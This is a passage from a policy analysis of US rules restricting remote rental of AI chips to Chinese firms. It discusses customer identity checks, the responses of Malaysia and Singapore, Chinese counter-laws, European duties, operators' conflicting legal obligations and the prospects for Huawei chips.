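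Recovered money is an incomplete measure of how well KYC works, because it leaves out criminals who avoid banks for fear of being questioned. The total amount of criminal money is also a rough guess. Pol's estimate is good evidence that authorities rarely recover the money, but weaker evidence that KYC deters nobody.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested identity checks for *Global Shell Games* (2014) by posing as consultants and emailing more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper proof of identity, and 22 percent included no request for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The experiment is more than a decade old, but its result matters for data centres because a hidden tenant would probably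 use the same kind of shell company.

Vetting should be easier for large computing customers than for bank customers. At $2 per GPU-hour, a tenant just over the §744.24 threshold pays about $13 million a year for its 758 H100s. An operator could spend $50,000 investigating that tenant, less than 0.4 percent of the income, whereas a bank could not spend that much on an ordinary account. Large clusters also need buildings, power and expensive machines, which are harder to hide than a bank transfer. These advantages disappear for small customers, such as a student renting one server, whom the 2024 draft would have covered.

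Banks have other advantages over data centres and clouds. Several banks may handle the same money, so one can catch what another missed. A court can also return money after freezing an account, but nobody can take back a finished training run. Most countries enforce international standards for bank checks, while the limits on renting AI chips to Chinese companies come from American law alone.

On this evidence, KYC should work better for large tenants than it does for bank customers, as long as the operator wants to find the truth.

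### Malaysia's controls

Host governments have a reason to act against evasion. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate it with measures including new licence requirements and Entity List designations for the companies involved.

Malaysia's first step was to control chips leaving the country. Since 14 July 2025, its trade ministry has required a Strategic Trade Permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. The ministry used the "catch-all" provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, according to Mondaq.

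The permit does not cover a Shanghai company that uses chips remotely while they stay in Johor. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, made a similar point on 12 November 2026, when reporters asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports him saying that if the company bought chips for its own use in data centres, he could not see what law would justify an investigation. The next day his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, which Malaysian law does cover.

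Johari also announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that he has since limited the duty to chips under American export controls. (The article misdates the export permit to July 2026 instead of July 2025.) The ministry is already gathering customer information, but the duty does not yet have its own law. The Digital Ministry expects to introduce a data-centre bill in Parliament in 2027.

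Like a seller checking electricity bills, officials could use these figures to spot a large gap between chips and power use, but not a small one. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and neither necessarily draws its full rating. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites, but he said the government would confirm information for American officials on request. An operator should therefore expect its declaration to reach BIS and make sure it matches what its supplier has been told.

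Malaysia also plans to bill data centres for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use. In Johari's example, a site that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for all 100. The charge is mainly meant to stop companies from holding power they don't need, but it would also make it more expensive to use an empty hall as cover for smuggling.

After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise operators not to host or serve any of them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The ministry said that PT Megaspeed International, which BIS had listed under Malaysia, is Indonesian and does not operate or rent a data centre in Malaysia. An operator that searches the Entity List only for companies in its own country could miss a company listed under the wrong country.

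### Singapore's search for "trusted access"

Singapore has used its laws against false declarations, as in the case of the 917 servers. According to The Straits Times, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains that the American Justice Department and FBI gave little help with its investigations despite repeated requests. The complaint relates particularly to Super Micro, an American server supplier with an office in Singapore. Singapore's police can demand records from a local buyer, but they may need American help to get records from a supplier based in the United States.

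Hours after BIS announced the November rule, two Singapore ministries said they were exploring "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", but did not explain what that meant. One possible model is the American list of approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates. Singapore could offer regular inspections and audited customer lists in return for licence exemptions for named companies. Local operators would gain most, since their American competitors are already exempt from the destination requirement.

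Remote use would be the harder part of any such agreement. Singapore says it does not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' export controls, but does not accept a legal obligation to enforce those controls. American officials would probably want to know who would act if an approved operator secretly rented its chips to a Shanghai company without making a false statement to anyone in Singapore.

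### China's objection

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised necessary measures, according to Global News. He announced no specific countermeasure. Leah Fahy of Capital Economics told The Straits Times that China might tighten its export controls on critical minerals. That would hurt manufacturers more directly than data centres.

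China already has laws that could affect an operator. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue in Chinese courts. The commerce ministry can also order Chinese companies not to comply with particular foreign laws. China's Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies. A Chinese tenant may therefore hesitate to supply ownership documents that could reach BIS.

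### Duties in Europe

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom appears to impose a general duty on operators to find out who uses AI chips or who owns those users. The EU requires data centres of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy performance, and its NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for data-centre and cloud companies, but neither law deals with customers' nationality. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, concerns the security of services, as NIS2 does.

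The closest European equivalent is the EU's October 2025 sanctions package against Russia, which restricts AI and high-performance computing services for the Russian government and companies established in Russia. Providers therefore have to identify Russian customers, but the package does not restrict services to Chinese ones. An operator in Frankfurt with American chips still has to follow §744.24 when it serves a company from Shanghai.

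### An operator under conflicting laws

An operator may be unable to satisfy its supplier, its tenant and every government involved.

| Source of the duty | What the operator may have to do | What it risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| American export law | Obtain a licence or stop the service, and explain who its customers are | Penalties and loss of new chips |
| The tenant's contract | Keep customer information confidential and continue the service | A claim for damages |
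| Chinese law | Avoid carrying out foreign measures against Chinese companies | Lawsuits and loss of assets in China |
| EU data-protection law | Have a valid reason to send personal details abroad | Fines |

Confidentiality is likely to be the most common conflict. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. National Law Review notes that if an operator honours such an agreement, its silence is a red flag for the chip seller. In Europe, a legal obligation can justify sharing personal data only if it comes from EU or national law, so an American rule is not enough. The operator has to rely on another ground, such as a legitimate business interest, and protect the data it sends. Protecting the data is easier if the operator sends only its ownership findings.

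Ending a service is riskier. Suppose the Johor company has an office and bank accounts in Shenzhen, and BIS refuses a licence for its largest Shanghai tenant. If the company cuts off the tenant, the tenant might sue in China and go after those accounts. It might also sue in Malaysia for breach of contract. English courts often excuse a party when performance becomes illegal in the country where it takes place, and Malaysian courts may look to English decisions. But the data centre is in Malaysia, where the rental is still legal. Without a clause that makes the service depend on American licences, the company could lose the Malaysian case.

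Most operators that need more American chips will probably follow American law even when it conflicts with Chinese law, because BIS can stop their next shipment. An operator with no assets in China faces little risk from a Chinese judgment unless another country's courts enforce it. Choosing between the two countries' laws is much harder for an operator owned by a Chinese group.

Colocation landlords cannot safely assume that the November rule leaves their services unaffected until BIS clarifies who must apply for a licence. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to The Business Times. YTL said the rule does not affect its colocation services. YTL's power company called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", but that denial does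 not address remote use, which does not require moving the chips to China.

### Whether customers will turn to Chinese chips

Nvidia argues that American limits push customers towards its Chinese competitors. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called export controls a failure and said they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so it has an interest in making this argument.

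For rented chips, the argument depends on whether China can make enough replacements. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about four-fifths as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so it would take about 1.25 million of them to replace the million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target and sold every chip to companies that had lost their rentals, the chips would replace less than half of the lost computing power. Huawei and its Chinese competitors make other AI chips, but companies in China already want those for their existing data centres.

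Because of the shortage, Nvidia's argument is weak for the next year or so, but it is stronger over a longer period. A Chinese developer that cannot rent American chips has a reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips and order them in advance, and those orders help pay for new factories. Controls that reduce China's computing power now could therefore strengthen Nvidia's competitors later.

The Straits Times suggests that the new paperwork could also push South-East Asian companies towards Chinese alternatives. But BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. An operator that installed them might lose its supply of Nvidia chips, and Huawei has few Ascend chips to spare for export. Buying from AMD would not avoid the paperwork, since AMD's advanced chips are under the same controls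 as Nvidia's.

Chinese customers could instead rent computing power in the United States, where §744.24 does not apply. The Straits Times expects the big American cloud companies to avoid the risk of accepting them, especially those that compete with the cloud companies. If an American company did accept them, the rule would move income from Johor to Virginia without reducing China's computing power.

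The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China also works against the limits on renting. Its conditions allow shipments of a product to China and Macau to reach half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Each chip sold this way reduces the need for a Huawei chip, but it also replaces computing power that the November rule was meant to deny.
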